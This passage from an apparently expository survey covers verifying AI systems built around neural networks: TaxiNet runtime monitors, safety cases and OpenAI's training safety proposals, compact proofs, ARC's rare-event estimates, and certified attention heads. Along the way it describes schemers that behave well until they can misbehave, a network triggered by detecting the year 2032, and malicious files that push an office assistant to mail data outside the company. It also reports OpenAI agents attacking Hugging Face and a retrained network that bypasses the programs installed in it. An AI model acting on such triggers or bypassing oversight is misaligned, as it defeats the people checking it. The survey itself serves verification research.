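The result let them determine what the network must do in particular positions. Suppose the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and points between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right. Only a left turn will keep it within the limits. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left: the correct one, one with the correct distance but the plane pointing roughly straight ahead, and one with the correct angle but the plane near the centre. The derived specification accepts all three, although two are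 wrong.

The difference is large in practice. The researchers publish how often the network returned each estimate for each true position. If we multiply the frequencies for this position, treating errors in distance and angle as independent, as their model does, the estimate is exactly right about 31 per cent of the time and harmless about 74 per cent of the time. A demand for accuracy would fault the network far more often than safety requires. (One dangerous estimate in four is still far too many for an aeroplane.)

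Specifications like this one are slightly stronger than the weakest assumption, but developers can test them on single labelled pictures, whereas the assumption concerns whole sequences of estimates.

The assumptions were also small. In the simplest model, the controller and the plane together had 99 states, and the assumption that refers only to estimates had 7. In the finest model, which had 303 possible estimates, the controller and plane had 92,709 states and that assumption had 301. The calculation for the finest model took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

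None of this shows that the network meets the requirement. The researchers judged that infeasible to prove, partly because the network is complex and partly because $M_2$ also contains the camera and everything that affects its pictures, such as changing light. Even with a complete understanding of the network's internals, they would have needed a mathematical description of which pictures the camera can produce from each position.

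Their proposed runtime monitor instead checks the sequence of estimates and aborts as soon as the sequence leaves the permitted set. The plane doesn't know its true position, so the monitor has to rely on the estimates alone, which makes it stricter. Using the network's error rates on 11,108 pictures, the researchers confirmed that the plane in their model never breaks its limits with the monitor in place. But as runs get longer, the probability that the network violates the assumption tends to 1, so the monitored plane will eventually abort. This was true of both versions of the network they examined, though the probability rose much more slowly for the more accurate one.

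### When the network sometimes fails

A contract of this kind does not show how dangerous it would be if the network broke it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) use probabilities to address this in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark groups and measured the network's errors for each group. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of the bright pictures but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones.

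They then combined each set of error rates with a model of the controller and the plane, and calculated the probability that the plane breaks its limits during two 20-step stretches. The figures below are worst cases for a plane that has at least a 90 per cent probability of starting straight and on the centre line.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
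| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| one model from all pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and much too low for a dark one.

Watson and colleagues also work backwards from a limit $\epsilon$ on the probability of failure to a condition on the start. Let $b$ list the probability of failure from each starting position, and let $x$ list the probability of starting at each. The overall probability of failure is then $x \cdot b$, so the weakest condition on the start that keeps it within the limit is $x \cdot b \le \epsilon$. This resembles the weakest assumption, except that it restricts where the plane starts instead of what the network does.

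For journeys whose lighting nobody can predict, they prove a composition rule. Suppose there is a condition $\varphi$ such that any stretch that starts with $\varphi$ true fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, and otherwise ends with $\varphi$ true again. Then $k$ stretches in any order fail with probability at most

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^k$$

Here $\varphi$ carries the argument from one round to the next, as the facts about labels did for the office assistant. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, they proved the premise with $\epsilon = 0.306$, which gives a bound of 52 per cent for two stretches and 84 per cent for five. In a second case study, a simulated racing car on straight track, they proved it with $\epsilon = 0$, so the bound stays at zero for any length.

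Preparing the taxiway calculations took about 80 seconds, and combining stretches after that took very little time. The researchers warn that the rule's bounds aren't tight, and that readers should treat the probabilities with caution because the models are so simplified. They also assume that the lighting and the plane's position on a coarse grid fully determine how often the network makes errors.

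### Where the network's internals come in

The weakest assumption for the plane refers only to the network's interface, like the auxiliary facts in a circular proof, and not to any of TaxiNet's 24 layers. A discovery about the internals is therefore useful only for proving that assumption. But the requirement gives interpretability researchers a much smaller target than a list of every feature. For the office assistant, they only have to explain why the network never issues a request to send outside mail after a confidential read.

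Plain sampling gives every reply some probability, so strictly speaking no language model sampled this way satisfies the assumption. By the theorem, the assistant can then break the rule in at least one possible run, however unlikely. The company can either use ordinary code to block the forbidden replies or settle for a limit on their probability, as Watson and colleagues did for the plane.

The requirement also depends on what has happened in the run, whereas the network receives only the current context. Suppose the scaffold can build the same context in two runs, one in which the assistant has read a confidential file and one in which it hasn't. The network can't treat them differently, so to be safe it has to refuse the outside mail in both, including the lunch order to the caterer. Dobbe lists four things a controller needs in Leveson's framework: a goal, a way to affect the system,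 a way to observe its state and a model of the process. Trimming labels takes away the network's way to observe the state, which the scaffold can restore by fixing the labels in place.

### What a language agent lacks

The taxiway calculation required a finite interface, a model of the surroundings and a written description of the hazard, all of which are harder to obtain for most language agents.

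TaxiNet had at most 303 possible outputs in the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of a hundred tokens can take $10^{500}$ forms. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping outputs that the rest of the system treats alike, and our three kinds of reply are one such grouping. This grouping works because the scaffold recognises only a few tools. An agent that can run any script it writes is much harder to handle. Whether its reply sends data outside the company depends on what the script does, and no algorithm can determine that for every possible script.

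A model of how the plane moves fits into about a dozen lines, but a model of the office assistant's surroundings would have to include employees, a second assistant and files that anyone might have written. This hardly matters for the company's rule, since we can assume the worst of all of them and still rely on the scaffold's code. It matters a great deal if the hazard depends on how people react. Dobbe discusses a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the car's system couldn't identify the lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A requirement for the vision system derived from a model that assumed an attentive driver would have been too weak.

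The language agent has one advantage over a camera-based system. Ordinary code assembles the network's context, and engineers can read that code to determine which contexts it builds from which files and messages.

The hazard may be the hardest of the three to supply. Leveson, as Dobbe quotes her, traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements, not coding errors. Dobbe thinks large language models are especially prone to this problem because reasonable safety requirements are so hard to impose on something so flexible. The algorithm can derive requirements only from hazards that someone has written down, so it would miss the hazard of mailing the sales file to the wrong colleague, for example, which the company's rule doesn't forbid.

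Even a good requirement goes out of date as the system around it changes. Leveson also argues that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and accident research points to pressure to cut costs as one cause. If the company later gives the assistant a calendar tool that sends invitations to outside addresses, the old requirement won't cover those invitations. Someone has to notice the change and repeat the calculation.

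### Safety cases

Developers who can't build a formal model can still make a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

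Their procedure resembles a proof from contracts. Developers first define the whole system, including its software and the people who run it, and list the outcomes it must not cause, for example the model's weights leaving the server. They justify their assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the weights. Then they divide the system into subsystems, argue that no subsystem is likely to cause one of these outcomes alone, and consider how subsystems might cause one together.

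A safety case differs from a formal proof in that last step. The proof's composition rule guarantees that nothing is missing once the premises hold, whereas a safety case covers only the dangerous interactions that people have thought of. But a safety case can use evidence that falls short of proof, and its conclusion can be a probability. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent over the deployment period as an example of an acceptable limit.

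They distinguish four kinds of argument that developers can make: that the AI isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it behaves as intended even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from control depends mostly on $M_1$, and the argument from intended behaviour depends mostly on the network. They list interpretability as possible support for both.

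Even the argument from incapability depends on more than the network. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers are unlikely to find the best scaffold (the code around the model) for a given task, so a model that fails at a task in testing may succeed once somebody writes a better one. Developers then have to argue that gains from better scaffolds will be small, or that they will notice these gains in time.

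In September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposals under alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert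 in time.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment during training, so it relies heavily on isolating the model and trains frontier models without live internet access. The isolation is meant to reduce what the network itself must satisfy for the system to be safe. After an incident in July in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone and also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

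OpenAI expects to depend more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains broader access, so the network has to meet more requirements once the company no longer controls all of its surroundings. The September guidelines don't cover that stage because they apply only to reinforcement learning runs, not to deployment inside or outside the company.

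## From an explanation of the network's mechanism to a bound on its outputs

Suppose researchers find a circuit in the office assistant's network that detects the label and suppresses requests for outside mail. This doesn't yet prove that the network meets the requirement, because other parts of it might override the circuit.

Bounding the output also requires a limit on how much the rest of the network can counteract the circuit. The softmax function computes token probabilities from raw scores called logits. If one token's logit is $d$ below another's, its probability is below $e^{-d}$. Suppose that every request for outside mail has to include one particular token, and that in every labelled context the circuit pushes this token's logit 20 below that of some harmless token. If the rest of the network can raise it by at most 5, the gap is still at least 15, and the probability is below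 one in three million. If the rest can raise it by 10, the bound is only about one in 22,000. If it can raise it by 20, there is no useful bound.

So a proof needs a bound on the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. Researchers usually test an explanation by ablation, which means switching off the unexplained parts, or setting them to average values, and checking that the behaviour stays the same. But this covers only the inputs they try and the values they substitute.

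### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how to turn an explanation into a proof. Their theorems have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(l, M(t))] \;\ge\; b$$

Here $M$ is the network, the input $t$ and its correct answer $l$ are drawn together from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $f$ scores the network's output. The theorem is that the average score is at least $b$. For the office assistant, $\mathcal{D}$ could be a distribution over labelled contexts, and $f$ could be 1 if the reply contains no outside mail and 0 if it does.

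Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads the network's weights and computes a number. The argument shows that this number never exceeds the true average score, for any weights. Running the program on a particular network gives $b$, and the number of arithmetic operations in that run serves as the length of the proof.

The program could run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact score but takes an enormous amount of computation. It could also return zero without running the network, which is a valid lower bound but a useless one. With an explanation of the mechanism, the program can prove a bound above zero without trying every input. Where the explanation doesn't specify part of the network's behavior, the program assumes the values that would lower the score most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

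The researchers tried this on a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, which gives each input token a weight and passes on information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starts, and on average the networks answered 99.92 per cent of all sequences correctly.

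The head's query-key part sets the attention weights. In the trained networks, each number receives about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, almost regardless of which number comes last in the sequence. The output-value part determines how an attended number affects the answer, and it mostly copies the number. So the network attends to the largest number and outputs it. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a third path that leads directly from the last number to the output.

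The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The "cubic" proof, which needs computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. Roughly, a mixture of numbers can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. To certify 7, 50, 12, 30, it is therefore enough to check sequences that keep the largest number (50) and the last (30) and fill the other places with at most one other number from the original, such as 7, 50, 7, 30 and 12, 50, 12, 30. There are far fewer of these sequences, and the proof assumes the worst order for each.

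The sub-cubic proofs take even less compute, because they never loop over three numbers at once. They avoid this by finding the worst case for different parts of the network separately and adding the results, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to the score and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The two always cancel, but the separate worst cases add up to $-10$, because the first occurs when $y$ is 0 and the second when $y$ is 10. Gross and colleagues reduce this pessimism by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before they take the worst cases. Without that step, the best sub-cubic bound in the table below falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

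| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy (average over 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | about $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | about $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 0.702 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. But it guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 4.7 per cent, which is almost sixty times the actual rate, and the sub-cubic proof's bound is nearly 30 per cent. These bounds are too loose for a company that needs a failure rate of at most one in a million.

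These bounds have an advantage over an average estimated from samples. The cubic proof shows that the network is right on particular sequences and counts all the others as failures. The certified sequences could therefore form the domain of a contract that always holds, provided something kept the other sequences from reaching the network.

The tightness of a bound also depends on how good the explanation is. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter when the network matched its simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means.

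### Errors with no known structure

The query-key part of the small transformer is a product of several matrices. The strongest pattern in that product relates attention to the size of the number, and it is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, so replacing the whole product with this one pattern introduces only a small error. Another method needs less computation because it simplifies each matrix separately and never multiplies them out in full. Each simplification introduces a small error, and the proof must allow for these errors combining in the most damaging way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

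They call this problem compounding structureless errors. "Structureless" means that the errors look like noise, with no known pattern that could be used to prove they stay small.

Random matrices show how fast a worst-case bound can grow. A large matrix of independent random numbers, scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector, still roughly doubles the length of some vectors. If a network consisted of twelve such matrices in a row, a typical error would come out about as large as it went in. Bounding each matrix separately, however, means allowing for the error to double at every step, which gives a factor of 4,096. The true worst case is much smaller, because the vector that one matrix stretches most is very unlikely to come out pointing in the direction that the next one stretches most. Showing this requires analyzing the two matrices together.

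In the language of contracts, each layer assumes an input error of at most $e$ and guarantees an output error of at most $2e$. The composition rule is sound and every premise is true, but the conclusion is too weak to use. The proof about the juggling programs failed in a similar way until it included a fact about their right hands, which was easy to state. For a trained network, Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, understandable description exists of why the noise doesn't build up. Combining the layers' guarantees can therefore fail to give a useful bound on the network itself, even before it is connected to a scaffold or a mail tool.

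Larger networks have many more layers and contain components that the small transformer lacks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives certified bounds on how far single layers of a real language model can depart from their replacement networks in small neighbourhoods of given inputs, but carrying such bounds through the whole model is still only a plan.

Later compact proofs cover networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and on other operations from group theory. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better bounds there too. It also identifies having to write these proofs by hand as a practical bottleneck, and suggests deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared set of features.

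### Accurate steps, inaccurate explanation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) draws on program analysis. It treats an explanation as a readable program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates the symbols back into activations.

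They then set out axioms that a good explanation should satisfy and test four of them. Two concern single steps. A step of the program, given the network's real intermediate result, should produce the same symbols as the corresponding part of the network, and replacing that part with the step shouldn't change the final output. The other two apply the same requirements to the program run from the beginning up to a given step, so that each step uses what the earlier steps produced. Each axiom may fail on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs.

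An explanation can pass tests of its single steps but fail tests of the steps combined. If each of ten steps is wrong on one per cent of inputs, the errors may all fall on different inputs, so the whole program may be wrong on ten per cent. With a hundred such steps, it could be wrong on every input, so there is no guarantee. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' well-known explanation of a modular addition network originally came with evidence only about single steps.

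Their own case study is a two-block transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. The input is a formula, which is a list of conditions such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", and the network has to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition. Each formula has ten conditions and at most five variables. The researchers generated two million random formulas, half of them satisfiable, and trained the network on 60 per cent of them. According to their explanation, the first block splits the formula into its conditions and the second tries out possible values for the variables, which have at most 32 combinations.

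They used a separate set of 200,000 formulas for the analysis. They report that this explanation and the one for modular addition both satisfy the four axioms, but their evidence is statistical. It gives a confidence interval for the error rate on random formulas from the same generator, but doesn't bound what the network does on a formula chosen to fool it.

Translating activations into symbols helps limit the compounding of errors. An activation that is slightly off will usually translate into the same symbol, so the small error disappears before the next step. Digital circuits rely on the same effect when they treat any voltage near the upper level as a 1. In the worst case, the error rates of the steps then add up, whereas the errors in the matrices multiply. But this works only if the network's own computation passes through something like discrete symbols, which is more plausible when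 it solves a logic puzzle than when it replies to an email.

### Circuits that software can verify

The tests so far either cover a whole distribution loosely or rely on samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a strict limit on the unexplained parts, but only near chosen inputs. In image-recognition networks, they look for a circuit whose output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output when they fix everything outside the circuit at constant values. This must hold for every image within a given distance of the chosen ones.

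To prove this, they combine the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use α-β-CROWN, a program that verifies properties of neural networks, to show that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. To find the circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time for as long as the verification succeeds. A second version of the guarantee lets the parts outside the circuit take any value they could reach on inputs from a given region.

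This means that, within the region in question, the full network meets any requirement that the circuit meets with more than $\delta$ to spare. Hadad and colleagues also found that circuits from the usual sampling methods could stop matching the network after even infinitesimal changes to the image.

A toy example in the paper shows that a network can have more than one faithful circuit. Six components each compute a digit from the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network combines the six digits with $\oplus$ (0 for equal digits, 1 for different ones). The result is always $x_2$. One component computes $x_2$, so it is a faithful circuit. Two others compute $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which combine to give $x_2$, so together they form another faithful circuit that shares no components with the first. Someone who wants to know how the network works would have to choose between the two circuits,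 but either one is enough for a bound on outputs.

Bounding outputs is harder for language models, partly because a small change to a text doesn't correspond to a small numerical distance. In the preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (July 2026) instead defines the domain as a finite list of prompts. He takes tasks with a simple correct rule, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, and uses a solver to search for a prompt on which the circuit departs from the rule. If the solver proves that there is none, the circuit follows the rule on every prompt in the list.

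Somani uses a solver to verify four properties: the circuit follows the rule, it ignores changes that shouldn't matter, every connection in it affects the decision on at least one prompt, and the decision stays the same under any small change to the final activations. In a network with about 8,000 parameters, circuits of three and six connections passed on two tasks with 128 inputs each. Somani acknowledges that trying all 128 inputs would have shown whether the circuit follows the rule. The solver is more useful for the last property, which covers infinitely many possible changes.

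He then moved to a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which he first had to rebuild. He removed its normalisation layers, replaced the attention heads he wanted to keep with short symbolic programs, and retrained only the connections that carry these programs' results. A circuit of three connections then passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. Somani says explicitly that he verified this rebuilt network, not the original. On a very similar task with brackets, no circuit was exact unless it kept all 144 attention heads. For the quotation circuit, the solver also found a counterexample outside the declared list.

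Somani's earlier attempts with the small network are relevant to the concern that another pathway might override a circuit. When he installed the symbolic programs and retrained the whole network, it recovered its old performance by learning to bypass them. Anyone who looked only at its outputs would have thought the programs were producing them. For the larger network, he froze all the other parameters so retraining couldn't create a new bypass, although an existing one could remain.

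The claims about quotation marks are also narrow, because they compare only the scores of the two marks and ignore every other token. A similar result for the office assistant might be that the network always scores an inside address higher than an outside one. Plain sampling could still produce the outside address 40 per cent of the time. The proof also applies to the circuit with everything else switched off, so a claim about the whole network needs a further proof that the rest doesn't change which mark scores higher.

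### Borrowing from physics

A gas contains too many molecules to follow, yet its pressure depends on a few averages. Physicists use a general method called renormalisation to find which small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour. They average over the finest details, adjust the remaining description so it still predicts the same measurements, and repeat. Some quantities matter more after each round, while others gradually stop mattering.

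In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to apply this to neural networks. If a network's computation separates into scales, it might be possible to bound the influence of the fine detail without explaining it, which the compact proofs had no way to do. Greenspan and colleagues see hints of such scales in existing tools. For instance, when researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder, a general feature for scientists may split into separate features for Einstein and Turing.

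The paper is a research agenda and does not yet provide bounds. In physics, distance or energy provides a natural scale, but a language model has many candidates, including passage length and the strength of patterns in the activations. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks strictly fit the physical theory, and they hope for guarantees "or at least diagnostics" of when fine detail is safe to ignore.

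The "worst-case" in the title may be the hardest part to achieve. Averaging over fine details works well for a gas because nobody arranges the molecules. But someone who writes a malicious file for the office assistant to read can choose every word, and may look for a rare arrangement of words whose effect doesn't fade.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues also suggest considering what the unexplained parts typically do instead of what they could do in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, has made this its main project. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language.

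A heuristic explanation gives an estimate, not a proof. Where nothing is known about how two quantities are related, the estimate treats them as independent. In the example with twelve random matrices, it would predict that the error stays about the same size, which is correct for almost every error. If the prediction is wrong, ARC expects that some structure explains the failure and that adding that structure to the explanation will correct the estimate.

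ARC's main result this year is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a fixed function to each number in the result. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate a given network's average output without running it on any inputs.

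Wu and colleagues' method passes a description of the whole distribution of activations from layer to layer. The description includes the average of each activation and the covariances between activations. More detailed versions add higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, they prove that their best version reaches a small squared error $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, whereas sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used more common ones. At a width of 256 and with the same amount of computation, the method was around 1,000 times more accurate than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse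 than sampling.

The results on rare events matter more for safety. Someone who draws 5,695 samples will probably not see an event with a probability of one in 570,000. With about as much computation, Wu and colleagues estimated such probabilities with a typical error below 30 per cent. Because the estimates are differentiable, developers could in principle train a network to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that has never occurred in testing.

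These results are for networks with random weights. In a small training experiment, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees no longer hold once training gives the weights structure. The researchers list trained networks, realistic inputs and great depth as open problems. ARC has launched a public contest to improve the algorithms, again for random networks.

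In a June 2026 post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes how he thinks the method might extend to trained networks. Developers would record each piece of structure as it appears in the weights during training, then use these records to correct the estimates. He thinks the finished weights alone might not be enough, because cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. He also says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it.

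An older critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, argues that an explanation may not reliably include scheming, where a network behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave. Scheming may contribute nothing to the network's performance in training, so a method that looks for explanations of good performance could miss it. Someone who has since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the answers are now much clearer, though perhaps no more comforting.

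### Which contexts does the average cover?

Suppose ARC succeeds, and the company receives a reliable estimate that the office assistant's network requests a forbidden mail in one labelled context in a million. This is the weaker kind of guarantee, an average over some distribution of contexts, so the network may still fail every time on a particular text that is rare in that distribution.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) says the reason to study rare failures is that they may occur too seldom to find by sampling but become common when circumstances change. His example is a network that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

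We can still bound the failure rate if we know how much the distribution of contexts changes. If no context is more than $r$ times as likely in use as it was in the estimate, the failure rate is at most $r$ times the estimated one. But $r$ can be very large. Suppose a certain sentence always triggers the forbidden mail and occurs in one context in ten million, which is rare enough to be consistent with the estimated failure rate. If an outsider starts sending documents that contain the sentence, and they reach one context in a hundred, then $r$ is 100,000 and the failure rate is at least one per cent.

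The ARC researcher argues in his post that a network's weights need careful analysis because training has optimised them to look good to us and possibly to fool us. The natural process that produces real inputs has not been optimised in this way, so he considers it safe to learn about those inputs from samples. This is reasonable for a chatbot that answers separate questions from the public, if few users are trying to attack it.

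It is much less reasonable for an agent. The office assistant's contexts contain its own notes, summaries of its earlier replies, and files that it chose to open. The same trained weights that needed careful analysis help produce these inputs. Unlabelled sales figures may be rare in contexts sampled during the first week, when the notes file was almost empty, but common by the third month. The company can't avoid this by sampling again later, because ARC's plan is to train the network until the estimate is low enough, and each round of training changes what the network writes and therefore which contexts it receives. Other contexts come from the second assistant, whose weights are also trained, or from outsiders with something to gain.

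A better approach would be to estimate over whole runs. The random inputs would then be whatever the assistant doesn't control, such as the employees' first requests, the files on the server and the random choices in sampling. The calculation would include the scaffold, the tools and every use of the network, so it would account for the contexts that the assistant creates for itself. But a run with 200 replies of 100 tokens each applies the network 20,000 times in sequence, and present methods already work poorly with eight layers. The calculation would also need a model of how employees respond to what the assistant writes.

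A bound that holds separately for every context in a domain doesn't depend on how often each context occurs. It therefore still applies however much the assistant changes those frequencies, as long as every context the assistant encounters is in the domain.

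## The inputs a guarantee covers and the inputs an agent meets

For the office assistant, the guarantee about the network must hold in every labelled context the scaffold can build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and contexts of up to 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{500{,}000}$ possible contexts, and requiring a label at the top hardly reduces that number.

Nobody can check so many contexts one by one. A proof would have to cover every context that fits a description, such as "the label comes first and any text may follow". The certificates researchers have produced for real language models instead extend a finding about one text to inputs close to it. Their value to the company depends on how far from the original text they extend.

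### Attention heads in a small neighbourhood

Researchers usually learn what an attention head does by observing how it behaves on examples. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues (2023) found heads that react to repeated names. Given "Mary met John, and John said", such a head attends from the second "John" to the first. Two of these duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are in the first layer.

In the preprint *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether these heads keep behaving this way when the input changes slightly. The network turns each token into an embedding, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The researchers let every number in every embedding vary by up to a radius $\epsilon$ and calculated what a head could do anywhere in the resulting region.

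They describe the region with a formula that has a centre and many adjustable factors, each between −1 and 1. A head scores each token by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the embeddings, so the scores become quadratic formulas in the same factors. Changes that cancel in the network then also cancel in the calculation. Simpler methods bound the two vectors separately and lose track of how they vary together, as did the compact proofs that needed the least computation. GPT-2 also normalises the embeddings first, which adds an error term. If no other token's score can overtake the highest one within the region, the head's first choice is certified.

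Zhang and colleagues also certify that a minimum share of attention stays on particular tokens, and they bound how evenly a head spreads its attention. For both, they use the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose the bounds on three tokens' weights are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. The three lower bounds sum to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even though the bounds taken separately would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

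On 60 sentences with a repeated name, the two heads came out very differently:

| Head | Attends to the duplicate in the original sentence | Certified at $\epsilon = 0.0005$ | Certified at $\epsilon = 0.001$ | Certified at $\epsilon = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Head 0.1 was less consistent on the original sentences, so some of the difference was visible without a certificate. But its published role did not show how small a change to the input was enough to prevent certification. Certifying the two heads together requires both to pass, and at the smallest radius both passed on one of the 60 sentences. Two other heads in the same layer, 0.3 and 0.4, both passed on all 60 sentences at twice that radius.

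A stable attention head isn't necessarily useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two heads per layer, to find a marked token. In one pair, the steadier head contributed little, while the useful head's attention changed with the input.

A missing certificate doesn't show that a head would change its first choice, because the calculation allows for more than can happen. In the first of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, the method certified 70.2 per cent of the cases tested at radius 0.001, and a search found no counterexamples in 72.7 per cent. The figures were 47.9 and 78.1 per cent in the second layer, and 27.1 and 62.5 per cent in the third. After the first layer, the calculation also relies on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and then enlarged as a precaution. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but an estimate of this kind isn't a proof.

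How much text does such a region contain? Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a smaller language model. The closest pair differed by 0.030 in the coordinate where they were furthest apart, so radii of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. The region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence. Everything else in it consists of embeddings that no text produces. (GPT-2's embeddings may have different spacing.)

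The researchers chose these regions to model attackers who alter embeddings directly, and earlier work on verifying transformers did the same. An outsider who sends the office assistant a file can alter only the file's text, so a certificate at this radius covers only one of the contexts that outsider could produce. The company could have checked that context by running the network once.

Zhang and colleagues also built regions that do contain other sentences, by taking five paraphrases of equal length and everything between them. These regions were up to 3,500 times as wide. Two heads in BERT-tiny had looked equally stable in the small region, but in the wider regions one kept its first choice in 43 to 57 per cent of cases and the other in 0 to 57 per cent.

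### Replacement networks and paraphrases

Ladner and Althoff use paraphrases to test replacement networks. They take a sentence from Wikipedia, pick a word in it, and rewrite the text before that word. They swap one word for a synonym (a minor change), swap every content word (a medium change), or have a language model rephrase the sentence (a major change). For each layer $k$, they record the activations at the chosen word in every version and compute the smallest box, $\mathcal{H}_k$, that contains them.

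A transcoder is a replacement network that imitates a layer's multilayer perceptron. It is δ-equivalent to the original on this box if

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}_k(h) - \mathrm{TC}_k(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}_k$$

That is, the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ in any coordinate. For a sparse autoencoder, the condition compares the activations with its reconstruction of them. Ladner and Althoff need this condition because stable features alone prove little. A replacement network that always showed the same harmless features would be stable whatever the language model did.

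They then searched each box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from those of the original sentence. Their overlap scores imply that, in the worst layer, about 9 of the 20 features from GPT-2's sparse autoencoder stayed in the top 20 after a minor change, and about 2 did after a major one. For Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder, the figures were about 15 and 10.

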